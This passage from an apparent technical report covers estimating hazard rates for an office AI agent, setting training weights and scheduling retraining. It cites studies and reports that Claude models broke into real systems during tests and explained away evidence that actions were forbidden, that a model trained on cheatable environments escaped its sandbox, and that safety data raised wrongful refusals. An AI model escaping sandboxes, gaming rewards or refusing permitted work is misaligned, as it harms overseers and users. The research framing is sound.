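4. Divide by the total. Deletions and planted instructions still contribute 400 and 200, so the weight of C is 1,900 ÷ 2,500 = 76%.
5. Apply any floors and caps, then choose the sampling shares and importance weights.

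A count of 68 has a chance error of about 12%, but the weight calculated from it is more precise. If a hazard has weight w and its frequency is off by a small fraction e, its weight is off by about w × (1 − w) × e. The error here is 0.76 × 0.24 × 0.12, or about 2 percentage points. At launch, when C had a weight of 25% and only 4 cases a week, a weight based on a single week's count would typically have been off by about 9 points.

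### How much recent data to use

A short window contains few cases, so chance has a large effect on the estimate, but a long window includes data from before the rate reached its present level. OpenAI's forecasters faced the same trade-off and concluded that the most recent traffic might have been a better choice.

Suppose a hazard now occurs λ times a week, its rate has been rising by δ a week, and the developer averages the last n weekly counts. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the average has a variance of about λ/n. The data are n/2 weeks old on average, so the average falls short of the current rate by δn/2. Adding the variance to the square of this shortfall gives the mean squared error:

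error = λ/n + δ²n²/4

The error is smallest where its derivative is zero, at −λ/n² + δ²n/2 = 0, which gives

n = (2λ/δ²)^(1/3)

If every hazard grows by 5% a week, δ is 20 for A, 2 for B and 0.2 for C. The best windows are then 1.3 weeks for A, 2.7 for B and 5.8 for C. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) as a percentage of the current rate.

| Window (illustrative, 5% growth a week) | A: 400 a week | B: 40 a week | C: 4 a week |
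|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 6% | 16% | 50% |
| 3 weeks | 8% | 12% | 30% |
| 6 weeks | 15% | 16% | 25% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 30% | 33% |

One window does not suit all three hazards. Six weeks is about right for C but nearly triples the error for A.

The developer rarely knows δ, especially for a rare hazard, but can use a more common signal instead, such as weekly growth in the share of sessions with a payment tool. The window length also doesn't need to be exact. Doubling the best length raises the typical error by 29%, and halving it raises the error by 19%, so a developer who is unsure should choose the shorter window.

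Another option is to fit a straight line to the last n weeks and use its value at the end. This removes the shortfall but roughly quadruples the variance. For A, a 12-week line would have a typical error of 3% if its growth were linear. For C, the same line would have an error of 29%, worse than a plain six-week average.

None of this applies after a step change. When the connector goes live, the developer should drop the data from earlier weeks for C and start a new window.

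### Discounting old counts

Instead of dropping old weeks all at once, the developer can give them less and less weight. The gamma–Poisson model does this with two numbers for each hazard: a, a discounted total of cases, and b, a discounted total of sessions in millions. Each week, with y new cases and m million new sessions, they become

new a = γ × a + y

new b = γ × b + m

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The estimated frequency is a ÷ b. A gamma distribution with these two parameters gives the uncertainty range.

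The seven weekly counts in the CUSUM example were 3, 7, 4, 5, 9, 6 and 10. With a starting estimate of 4 and γ = 0.7, the weekly estimates are 3.7, 4.7, 4.5, 4.6, 5.9, 6.0 and 7.2. The 90% range after week 7 is 4.9 to 9.7. If a developer trusts the detector's date for the change, around week 5, they can restart the estimate there. This gives 8.3 a week, which is closer to the true rate of 8.

When the number of sessions is steady, a discounted estimate has the same variance and the same average age of data as a plain window of (1 + γ) ÷ (1 − γ) weeks. A discount factor of 0.7 therefore matches a window of 5.7 weeks, which is close to the best length for C. The factors that match the best windows for B and A are about 0.46 and 0.12. Discounting is no more accurate than a good window, but the estimate doesn't jump when an unusual week drops out of the data.

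The developer can also avoid choosing γ in advance by running several discount factors side by side and favouring those that have best predicted the following week's count. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a similar idea to keep a classifier up to date in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*. They combined several learners with different step sizes, so they didn't need to know beforehand how fast the class proportions would change.

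The developer can also update a frequency sooner by splitting it into each group's share of use and the rate within that group. In an earlier example, new users met hazard C at 2 per million sessions and experienced users at 12. These rates change slowly, so the developer can estimate them from months of data. The developer can measure the share of experienced users from the past week alone, because it includes hundreds of thousands of sessions. If that share jumps from 20% to 40%, the estimate rises from 4 to 6 per million before any extra cases appear. The method fails if the rates within the groups are changing too, so the developer still needs the direct count as a check.

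### When the grader was calibrated on old frequencies

Averaging a grader's probabilities can bias a new frequency estimate toward the frequency at the time of calibration. Suppose the developer calibrated a second-stage grader when 10% of flagged sessions were real cases. The grader gives a high score to 80% of real cases and 10% of false ones, so a high score then meant a 47% chance of a real case, and a low score a 2.4% chance. This week, 24% of flagged sessions have a high score. Averaging the probabilities gives an estimate of 13% real cases, but the true share is 20%, since 0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 24%.

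*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) corrects this by repeating the estimation. Each time, the developer recalculates every session's probability as if the latest estimate were the true share, then averages the results to get the next estimate. In the example, the estimates are 10%, 13%, 16% and 17%, eventually settling at 20%. The method needs probabilities that were accurate at the old frequency.

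*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) estimates the true proportions using only the classifier's labels and a table of its mistakes. Each entry is the share of one kind of situation that the classifier labels as another kind. Multiplying the table by the true proportions gives the proportions of labels, so the developer can invert the table to recover the true proportions from the labels. With two kinds of situation, this is the Rogan–Gladen formula, and with more, it also separates hazards that the grader mixes up. If the grader labels 10% of payment cases (C) as planted instructions (B), a rise in C from 4 to 40 cases a week adds 3.6 cases to the count of B, and the inversion removes them. The method works only if the grader responds differently to each kind.

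Both methods assume label shift, meaning that the proportions change but each kind of situation looks the same as it did when the developer measured the grader. This is reasonable if more customers start paying the same sorts of invoices, but wrong if attackers move planted instructions from emails to calendar invitations, where the grader often misses them. Both methods would then underestimate how often planted instructions occur, and the developer could discover the error only by labelling new sessions.

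Estimates based on user reports need a stronger assumption. Morandi and Viswanathan estimated a chat system's quality from simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with dissatisfied users more likely to respond. They estimated quality within each topic, then weighted the topics by their share of all conversations. A naive average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. The weighted estimate was wrong by 4 to 13 points when they supplied rough prior knowledge of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Without that knowledge, it was wrong by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and response rates fit the same ratings. A developer who counts hazards from complaints has the same problem, since few complaints could mean few hazards or few users who complain.

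### Hazards with no recorded cases

Suppose the agent can now share folders outside the company, and an audit of 1,000,000 sessions finds no case in which it might have leaked a document. If the true frequency were 3 per million, the chance of finding none would be e^(−3), or about 5%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the frequency is therefore about 3 per million, or nearly 4 per million if the audit catches only 80% of cases.

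Whether this matters depends on severity. If a leak has a severity of 20, the upper limit of 3 per million would give leaks 60 ÷ 860 = 7% of the launch weights. A standard gamma–Poisson estimate that starts from half a case gives 0.5 per million, or about 1% of the weight. But the upper limit is a poor basis for a weight when the audit is small. If an audit of 50,000 sessions found no leaks, the limit would be 60 per million, and leaks would still get 60% of the weight. The developer should audit more sessions in that case.

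Zero counts are also common when the developer divides users into small groups. Partial pooling pulls the estimate for each small group towards the overall rate, as Morandi and Viswanathan's model does for topics with few ratings. Suppose each group's estimate starts from 4 cases in 1 million sessions. A group with no cases in 250,000 sessions then has an estimated frequency of 4 ÷ 1.25 = 3.2 per million, while a group with no cases in 10 million sessions has one of 4 ÷ 11 = 0.36 per million.

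### Floors, caps and effective sample size

A floor on a hazard's sampling share or weight keeps the hazard in training when its estimated frequency is very low. With a floor on the sampling share, the importance weight corrects for the extra sampling, so the objective stays the same and the developer only has to run some extra episodes. With a floor on the weight, the developer deliberately changes the objective to protect against an estimate that is too low.

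In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) gave each task at least a 10% chance of selection so that training could not get stuck on a few tasks. After the connector's arrival, a 10% floor would raise the office agent's sampling share for planted instructions from 8% to 10%, leaving 15% for deletions and 75% for payments. With ten or more hazards, a floor that high would leave no room to vary the shares, so the developer would need a lower one.

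Caps limit how much each episode can count. In the earlier example, keeping the launch shares after the connector arrived gave importance weights of 800 for A and B and 8,000 for C. The effective sample size measures how much information remains when episodes count unequally. If wᵢ is the importance weight of episode i, it is

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢ²

For 1,000 hazard episodes, the effective sample size is about 410, so the gradient is roughly as noisy as one from 410 equally weighted episodes. Capping the importance weight at 4,000 raises the effective size to 571 but reduces C's share of the objective from 77% to 63%. Changing the sampling shares to match the weights keeps C at 77% and brings the effective size back to 1,000. A cap is therefore mainly useful when the developer cannot yet build enough payment episodes.

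The developer also needs to limit the total amount of hazard training. Suppose the training set had 5,000 episodes of A, 2,500 of B and 2,500 of C at launch. To match the new weights without removing any episodes, the developer would need 25,000 episodes of C, which would more than triple the hazard total and crowd out ordinary tasks.

Adding safety data can make a model refuse more harmless requests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Portuguese-language model trained on example answers. Its developers raised the number of harmful requests used to write refusals from 50 to 465 but kept the amount of general data fixed, so general data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%. The rate at which the model wrongly refused harmless requests nearly doubled, and restoring the share of general data reversed most of the increase. *DataRx* (2026), which also studies training on examples,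 reports that improvements in safety generally came with more wrongful refusals. In some cases, adding more safety data made attacks succeed more often, possibly because the models had overfitted to a narrow set of risks.

Reinforcement learning can produce similar failures. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), training on harmful prompts alone led the model to exploit its reward, while adding harmless prompts gave a better balance between safety and refusal. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents to say when a question had no answer. When the researchers changed the data proportions, an agent trained from scratch refused 52.2% of questions, while one that had first learned from examples answered even the unanswerable questions.

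These results do not give a universal limit. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a safety environment with five harmful tasks for every harmless one, which would seem extreme by the standard of the Portuguese model. But this was one of several environments in the run, and its judge also scored responses to harmless tasks. The office agent's developer should therefore measure wrongful refusals directly, for example by counting how often the agent declines to pay a correct invoice, and set the cap where that rate starts to rise.

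### Raising weights faster than lowering them

Setting the weight too low for a newly common hazard usually does more harm than leaving it too high for one that has become rare. If C has risen to 40 cases a week and the developer keeps the launch weights, the mix is wrong while 2,600 units of harm are at stake each week. If C has fallen back to 4 and the developer keeps the higher weight, the mix is equally wrong, but only 800 units are at stake. It also takes longer to detect that C has halved than that it has doubled, as the earlier delay calculations showed.

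One possible rule uses the new estimate whenever it is higher than the old one, but lets the estimate fall by at most 20% a week. If the developer withdrew the connector and C dropped from 40 to 4, the estimate would take about ten weeks to fall that far.

The rule biases estimates upward because it accepts every chance rise in full but only part of every chance fall. If C's true rate stays at 4 a week and the developer uses single weekly counts, the estimate averages about 4.9. Deletions have almost no bias because their count varies by only about 5% from week to week. The rule therefore shifts weight towards rare hazards, and smoothing the counts before applying it reduces the shift.

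The limit should apply to frequencies, not weights. A rise in C's weight has to lower the weights of A and B, so a rule that stopped those two from falling would also stop C's from rising.

### When training changes its own data

With the connector, the agent meets hazard C 40 times a week. If training cuts its failure rate on C from 10% to 1%, incidents fall from 4 a week to 0.4, but the agent still meets the hazard 40 times a week. If the developer weighted hazards by severity × incidents, and the agent still failed 10% of the time on A and B, the weight of C would drop from 77% to 25% because the training had worked. The next policy would then get much less practice with payments, and the failures could return.

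In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of such loops, in which a model's predictions change the data on which developers later retrain it. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model. At a stable point, the model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model could still do better on the data that it would itself produce.

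A toy calculation shows both outcomes for weights based on incidents. Suppose each hazard's failure rate is inversely proportional to its weight. If re-estimation starts from the launch weights after the connector arrives, the weight of C alternates between 25% and 83% forever. If failure rates are instead inversely proportional to the square root of the weight, they respond less to changes in weight and the swings die out. The weight of C goes from 25% to 81%, 54%, 69% and 62%, and settles at 64%, below the 77% that the weighting formula gives. Real policies don't follow such simple curves, and neural network training doesn't meet the conditions of the proof.

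Counting hazard situations breaks this loop for planted instructions but only weakens it for deletions, because the agent can make deletions rarer by avoiding the delete command. For deletions, the developer can count earlier events, such as requests to tidy up or free disk space, which depend much less on the agent's habits.

With constant weights, the agent keeps training on problems it has already solved, which uses computing time but does little to the policy. In GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, a prompt changes the model only if its attempts get different scores. If the agent fails 1% of the time on every payment prompt and makes 8 attempts at each, about 92% of these prompts contribute nothing, though they start to contribute again if failures return. The sampler designed by Ramesh and colleagues would draw payment prompts about 13 times as often to give C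 its full intended share of useful prompts. The sampler caps this factor, which also stops a nearly solved hazard from using most of the computing time.

Failures do not always return quickly when training leaves out hazards. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that operates a computer through its screen, first on examples of ordinary tasks, safe ways around hazards, and refusals, and then with reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks only. During the second stage, success on ordinary tasks rose from 49.7% to 54.2%, while the share of attacks the agent avoided fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. This was a single training stage on a small model, so it does not show what would happen over several rounds without hazard episodes. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, models trained on three families of puzzles one after another tended to forget the earlier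 ones.

### Do new weights change what the agent does?

Older research gave reason to doubt that weights have a lasting effect in deep learning. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton trained image and text classifiers with some classes weighted up to 256 times as heavily as others. The weights had a large effect early in training, but for most ratios it disappeared after enough passes through the data. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the effect, but dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the work and found much the same.

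Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained the result mathematically for models that can separate all their training examples. Roughly, once a network classifies every example correctly and confidently, there is little error left for the weights to multiply. Reinforcement learning differs because the agent keeps making new attempts, training often stops after a few hundred steps, and a penalty often keeps the policy close to its starting point. The old finding is therefore stronger evidence about hazards the agent has nearly solved than about those where it still fails.

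Recent experiments with language models give mixed results. *PRISM* (2026) tested whether adding science problems to a training mix of mathematics and code improved three models. Adding them during reinforcement learning changed the science score by between −1.3 and +2.0 percentage points. Adding them during mid-training, an earlier stage of training on selected text, raised the score after reinforcement learning by 11 to 17 points. By this measure, the reinforcement learning mix had little effect. But the benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, while a hazard weight is meant to change whether an agent pauses before paying an invoice, and the agent may already know how to pause.

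A task's share of the training samples can also differ from its influence on training. Wu and colleagues gave each task the same chance of selection and measured the gradients. The squared gradient was up to 15 times as large for programming as for mathematics problems, and up to 33 times as large for simple arithmetic as for harder mathematics. The tasks with the largest gradients did not improve the most. If payment episodes produced small gradients, C could make up 77% of the episodes but have much less than 77% of the effect on training. The developer can check this by recording each hazard's gradient size during training.

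The same study found that changing the shares affects results. Sampling tasks with large gradients more often lowered the largest model's accuracy on the hardest mathematics set from 41.4% to 34.2%. In *Olmo 3* (2025), reinforcement learning on a single domain could lower performance in other domains, while training on a mix of domains steadily improved performance across them.

The closest evidence about safety comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had trained two versions of one of these models, Claude Mythos 5. The first was trained with a few early alignment environments, such as tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, which rewarded the model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. The second was trained without these environments and was also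 penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. Alignment tests at the time showed a small decline, within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it.

Anthropic now considers removing the environments a mistake that likely contributed to the model's unusually poor alignment. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of reinforcement learning and continued training it with a broader set of alignment environments. It then scored how far the models explained away evidence that an action was forbidden or had real effects, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The median score was 6 for the copy before this additional training, 2 after it, and 4 for the released model.

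This experiment is better evidence than the comparison of the two original versions, because those versions also differed in their rewards. It supports keeping hazard episodes in training, but it tested a broader set of environments, not a different weight on the same ones. The original tests are also a warning that a developer who lowers a weight and sees no clear change may have a test too noisy to detect one.

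The training mix can also cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, which it had not done to that degree before the training. During a month-long review in spring 2026, Anthropic also flagged more than 10% of the environments in its normal training mix for faults such as broken tasks and exploitable rewards. Before tripling the weight of C, the developer should check its payment episodes. If any of them reward the agent for asking the user to confirm every payment, a higher weight will mostly teach it to ask for confirmation.

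None of these studies varied the weight of one hazard in a large agent and measured how often the agent failed on it. The office agent's developer could do this with three short training runs from the same starting point, setting C's weight to 25% in the first, 50% in the second and 77% in the third. It could then test each policy on new payment situations in a simulated office. It would need about 2,300 independent test situations per policy to have an 80% chance of telling a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate. Repeating each run with a different random seed would show how much the failure rate varies when the weights stay the same.

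## How often to re-estimate and retrain

To keep training weights current, a developer has to watch the hazard counts, re-estimate the weights and retrain the agent. Watching and re-estimating take far fewer resources than retraining, so the developer can do them much more often.

A developer can check the counts every day or even every hour. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial Amazon service that checks deployed models for drift by analysing data in hourly batches. For the office agent, graders would read each day's logs and a detector would update its running total. Daily checks need a higher alarm threshold than weekly ones to keep the same false-alarm interval. For the CUSUM detector that looks for a doubling of wrong payments (hazard C), the threshold rises from 4.64 to 6.6. Even so, if the payments connector raised C from 4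 cases a week to 40, daily checks would typically detect the increase in about two days.

Re-estimating the weights takes little work because the graders have already labelled the sessions and only arithmetic remains. The office agent's developer could do it every week or, for a very rare hazard, after a set number of new cases. *Modyn* (2023), a platform for training models on changing data, can start training after a set amount of new data, a set time, a drop in accuracy or a change in the data. New weights don't affect the deployed agent until a training run uses them, but they show how far out of date the current policy is.

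Retraining takes computing power, new episodes, safety tests and a gradual launch, and every new policy may have new faults. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) notes that retraining a leading language model is so slow and expensive that its safety training is often months behind the latest attacks. A separate classifier that screens requests can be much smaller, so developers can update it far more often. Some agents also have much faster training cycles. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has a five-hour cycle.

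### A simple schedule

Let K be the cost of one retraining. Let staleness be the extra harm per week that the current policy causes compared with a policy trained on today's situations, and suppose it grows by c each week. K and c must use the same unit of harm, which in the office example is one wrongful deletion. K = 100 then means that the developer considers the cost of one retraining equivalent to 100 wrongful deletions or two wrong payments.

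To estimate c, the developer can test an old policy and a newly trained one on the same simulated situations, drawn from this week's mix. If the five-week-old policy would cause 90 units of harm a week and the new one 50, the extra harm from staleness has grown to 40 units a week in five weeks, so c = 40/5 = 8.

If the developer retrains every T weeks, the staleness cost rises from 0 to cT before each retraining, so it averages cT/2. Retraining itself costs K/T a week. The total is

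average weekly cost = K/T + cT/2

This is lowest where its derivative is zero, at −K/T² + c/2 = 0, which gives

T = √(2K/c)

With K = 100 and c = 8, the best interval is 5 weeks, and the weekly cost is 20 for retraining plus 20 for staleness.

A lag L between collecting the data and deploying the new policy means that each policy is based on older data while it is in use. With a 3-week lag and a 5-week retraining interval T, the data are 3 weeks old when the policy is deployed and 8 weeks old when it is replaced. The staleness cost then averages c × (L + T/2), so the lag adds cL = 24 a week. This added term does not depend on T, so the best interval is still 5 weeks.

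| Weeks between retrainings (illustrative) | Retraining cost a week | Staleness cost a week | Total without lag | Total with a 3-week lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 8 | 58 | 82 |
| 3 | 33 | 12 | 45 | 69 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 64 |
| 8 | 13 | 32 | 45 | 69 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 74 |
| 20 | 5 | 80 | 85 | 109 |

Shortening the lag by a week saves 8 units a week, whatever the retraining interval. More frequent retraining can't remove the loss caused by the lag, which would still be 24 units a week even if retraining were free and continuous.

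The interval does not have to be exact. If the developer doubles or halves it, the cost without lag rises by 25%, from 40 to 50. This tolerance is useful because the developer sets K partly by judgement. Setting K at twice its true value makes the interval about 41% too long but raises the cost by only 6%.

### When staleness does not grow steadily

The formula assumes the staleness cost grows linearly with the policy's age. It may grow slowly at first, because weights that are only slightly wrong produce a policy almost as good as the best one. Suppose the cost is 1.6 times the square of the policy's age in weeks, which also gives 40 after five weeks. The best retraining interval is then 4.5 weeks without a lag and 3.4 weeks with a 3-week lag. A longer lag now shortens the best interval because each policy is older while in service, and its staleness cost rises faster with age.

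The staleness cost can also level off. If it never exceeded 15 units a week, the developer in the example would do best not to retrain for this reason, since retraining on any schedule would cost more than the harm it prevented. If the change is seasonal, as with invoices at the end of each month, staleness rises and falls by itself. Training on the average for the whole month would make more sense than retraining for each peak.

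The most important exception is a sudden jump, such as the launch of the payments connector. If jumps of 80 units a week occur at random, once every ten weeks on average, the expected staleness cost still grows by 8 a week, so a five-week schedule still costs 40 on average. But a fixed schedule doesn't use the information in the logs. Retraining may happen just before a jump, when there is nothing new to learn, and then not again for five weeks.

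If a developer instead retrained only after an alarm, the cost would be about 17 a week if each alarm came one week after the jump, 29 if it came after three weeks, and 40, the same as the fixed schedule, if it came after five. These figures leave out the lag, which adds 24 to both approaches, and false alarms, which would add about 1 if one came every 104 weeks. Alarms therefore work best for large changes in common hazards, which detectors find quickly. They would work poorly for a 50% rise in C, which takes about 11 weeks to detect.

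### Updating weights with planned releases

Many developers retrain their models anyway to make them more capable. K is then only the extra cost of changing the hazard mix in that run, such as building more payment episodes and testing for wrongful refusals. If K is 10 instead of 100, the best interval falls from 5 weeks to 1.6, so a developer who releases a model every month should use the latest weights in every release.

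Some companies release models even faster. Google released about one model a month in its faster, cheaper Flash line, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Gemini 3.7 Flash came three weeks after the previous update, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, reported that Google was still speeding up its releases with Gemini 4 Neon.

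Releases are less regular for any single model. Google expected to release the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but Fortune reported in early September that it was still not out. An office agent built on a model like that could keep its old weights for months while other models in the family were updated. A release date also doesn't show when the developer last re-estimated its hazard frequencies, because a new model can come from a training mix that is six months old.

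### Fixed schedules against alarms

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining rules in 3,933 simulated runs. In each run, a classifier labelled a stream of examples, and the correct way to label them changed partway through. Each rule had a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The old model stayed in service while a new one was in training, and each retraining had to finish before the next could begin.

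One rule was to retrain at fixed intervals. Another was to retrain when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and a third was to retrain when ADWIN, the window-based detector described earlier, detected a change in the error rate. The table shows accuracy on artificial data after the change, for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

| Rule | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
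|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule beat the triggered rules by 8.6 to 16 percentage points under sudden and gradual change. Under recurring change, the triggered rules did better because they could respond soon after each switch, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. On real network-intrusion data, the schedule beat ADWIN by 27 points after a sudden change, although this result comes from only three versions of the data stream.

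The error-threshold rule lost because it used 66% to 77% of its budget before the change, when retraining brought no benefit. Dasari had set the threshold about 13% above the normal error rate. In one early test, the same threshold used all five retrainings before the change on two random versions of the data, and left all five until afterwards on a third. ADWIN retrained too little under gradual change, using only 30% of its budget, because the error rate never rose sharply enough to trigger it.

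ADWIN raised many false alarms on a set of credit-card and other online transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. In 51 of 54 settings, it used up its whole budget before the change occurred. Dasari found this while checking whether the data were suitable for the study, and left the data out of the main comparison. The result is still a warning for developers who monitor agents, because serious hazards are far rarer than fraud was in these data.

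A long lag can also halve the number of retrainings. Dasari's artificial streams had 10,000 examples, so a budget of 20 retrainings meant one every 500 examples. In the slow setting, each retraining took 520 examples to finish, so every second one was blocked and only about 10 took place. The office agent's developer would face the same problem with a five-week schedule and a six-week lag if it could prepare only one policy at a time. It would retrain every ten weeks, at a cost of 98 a week including the lag, compared with 89 for a planned interval of six weeks.

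Surprisingly, after a sudden change, the error-threshold rule was more accurate in the slow setting (71.7%) than in the fast one (49.3%), because the wait between retrainings stopped it from wasting its budget on noise. A developer could get the same benefit by setting a minimum gap between retrainings, without slowing down training.

The fixed schedule had some advantages in this study. The change came halfway through each artificial stream, so a schedule always had about half its retrainings left. All the models were simple linear classifiers that received the correct answer immediately after each prediction, whereas the office agent's developer may not learn of a wrong payment until a supplier complains weeks later. The triggered rules also monitored the overall error rate, while a CUSUM detector for hazard C monitors the hazard itself and accounts for its rarity. The study is therefore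 strong evidence against naive triggers but weaker evidence against well-calibrated ones.

Dasari also tested all the retraining rules on models that made a small update after every example. The choice of rule then hardly mattered, and models that were never fully retrained did about as well as the rest. This suggests that frequent small updates could replace some full retrainings, but the result depends on immediate, correct labels and may not carry over to an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

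### Studies that favour alarms

Nigenda and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a simulation. Retraining a model when its recent error passed a threshold led to clearly lower error than retraining it the same number of times at regular intervals. The model predicted one number from another using a straight line, and the true line shifted by a random amount after every 100 examples.

This setting suits alarms almost perfectly. The true answers contained no noise, so any prediction error meant that the line had moved, and false alarms were impossible. Retraining took no time and always produced a perfect model. The shifts varied in size, so the adaptive system could reserve retraining for when it was most useful. In Dasari's artificial data, by contrast, the classifier was wrong about 24% of the time even before the change, and random variation often triggered the threshold rule when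 there was no drift.

Triggers can still beat schedules on more realistic data if they are held to a budget. In *RCCDA*, Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025) designed a rule that keeps a running "debt", which grows with the resources each update uses and falls by a fixed allowance at every step. The rule estimates the benefit of an update from how far the model's loss is above its best past value and how fast the loss is rising. It updates the model only if this estimate exceeds a threshold that rises with the debt. An office developer who allowed one retraining every five weeks would add 1 to the debt for each retraining and subtract 0.2 every week, so only a large problem would trigger another retraining soon after the last.

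The researchers allowed an average of one update every ten steps and tested the rule on image classifiers. On PACS, a set of photographs, sketches and other pictures, the rule reached 73.0% accuracy when new kinds of image arrived in random spikes, compared with 55.3% for a fixed schedule. When new kinds arrived slowly in waves, the figures were 67.0% and 61.0%. On a set of handwritten and printed digits, the rule's advantage was 6 points for spikes and 1.5 for waves. Timing mattered more when change was abrupt. Each update was a few training steps and took effect immediately, so the experiments are weak evidence about a policy that takes weeks to train and test.

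Other studies also give some support to retraining when drift is detected. In *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2023) predicted rare failures of computing jobs and hard drives, using data from Google, Alibaba and the storage company Backblaze. They found that drift-triggered retraining could be more accurate and more efficient than periodic retraining. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), models that identify malicious software were about equally accurate under the two approaches.

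The quality of a developer's labels may matter more than how often it retrains. Piet and colleagues studied a classifier that detects attempts to get around a chatbot's safety training, using ten months of data from 2023. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a classifier trained only on the first month caught 95.8% of later attempts, and one retrained every week caught 99.7%. In the last month of data, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining.

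The researchers then made the task harder by starting with only a week of labelled data and allowing a false-positive rate of 0.3%. With correct labels for all new data, the classifier caught 99.8% of attempts when they retrained it weekly or monthly, and 99.6% when they retrained it every two months. When the classifier learned from its own labels instead, it caught 97.3% with weekly retraining, 95.6% with monthly retraining and 95.5% with retraining every two months. The attacks in these data changed slowly, so these intervals may be too long for faster drift.

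### Rules that weigh the costs

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether retraining is worthwhile. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) compares the cost of retraining with the cost of keeping a stale model. For each new request, the method calculates the old model's average error on recent labelled examples, giving more weight to examples similar to the request. It then subtracts the same weighted average for the model's training data. The staleness cost is the sum of these differences over all requests.

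The method therefore ignores changes that don't affect users. The researchers give the example of a property company whose customers ask only about mansions. Retraining after a change in the price of studio flats won't help those customers much. The researchers also measure retraining in wrong answers, so that five seconds of training might count as 150 wrong answers.

They tested three rules for when to retrain: when the staleness cost in one batch of data passes a threshold, when the total staleness cost since the last retraining passes one, or at a fixed interval. For each rule, they chose the threshold or interval that would have had the lowest cost on past data, then applied it to later data.

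Under steady drift, the second rule gives the same schedule as the one derived above, because the best time to retrain is always when the accumulated staleness cost equals K. The developer doesn't need to know c to apply it. In that example, the staleness cost averages 4 units in the first week after retraining, then 12, 20, 28 and 36. The total after five weeks is 100, which is the cost of a retraining. If a jump raised the staleness cost to 80 a week, the total would reach 100 in less than two weeks.

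Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared each rule's total cost with the lowest cost possible with perfect knowledge of the future. On three real datasets, the single-batch threshold cost 6% to 26% more than this minimum, the fixed interval 5% to 64% more, and ADWIN 74% to 286% more. On electricity-price data, ADWIN retrained 20 times on average, compared with about 2 times for the threshold rule. The comparison favours the researchers' own method because it measures cost by their definition of staleness. ADWIN's models were 2 to 14 points more accurate across the three datasets, but the gain did not justify the extra retraining at the retraining costs they set.

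*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) also uses forecasts to make the decision. Its method records how well a few past models, typically seven, did on later data. A simple regression on these results forecasts how the current model and possible future models will perform, and how uncertain each forecast is. The method then adds up the costs of retraining now and of waiting, through the end of the planning period, and retrains if doing so gives a lower 95th percentile of total cost. Using a high percentile instead of the average makes the method cautious about uncertain forecasts.

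The method had the lowest combined cost on six of seven datasets, and Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's threshold rule did slightly better on the seventh. On the electricity dataset, the method retrained 2.5 times on average when the retraining cost was low and almost never when it was high. Drift detectors retrained equally often in both cases because they do not account for this cost.

Regol and colleagues also proved a limit that can rule out retraining. If one more week of fresh data changes weekly harm by at most d, the best plan for the next T weeks contains no more than T − √(K/d) retrainings. With K = 100 and d = 1, the limit for ten weeks is zero. With d = 8, the limit is 6, while the simple formula gives only 2. The limit is therefore mainly useful for showing that retraining isn't worthwhile.

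Forecasting is harder for an agent than for these classifiers. A developer who retrains every five weeks would need more than half a year to collect seven past policies. By then the developer may have switched to a new base model, which would make the early results a poor guide.

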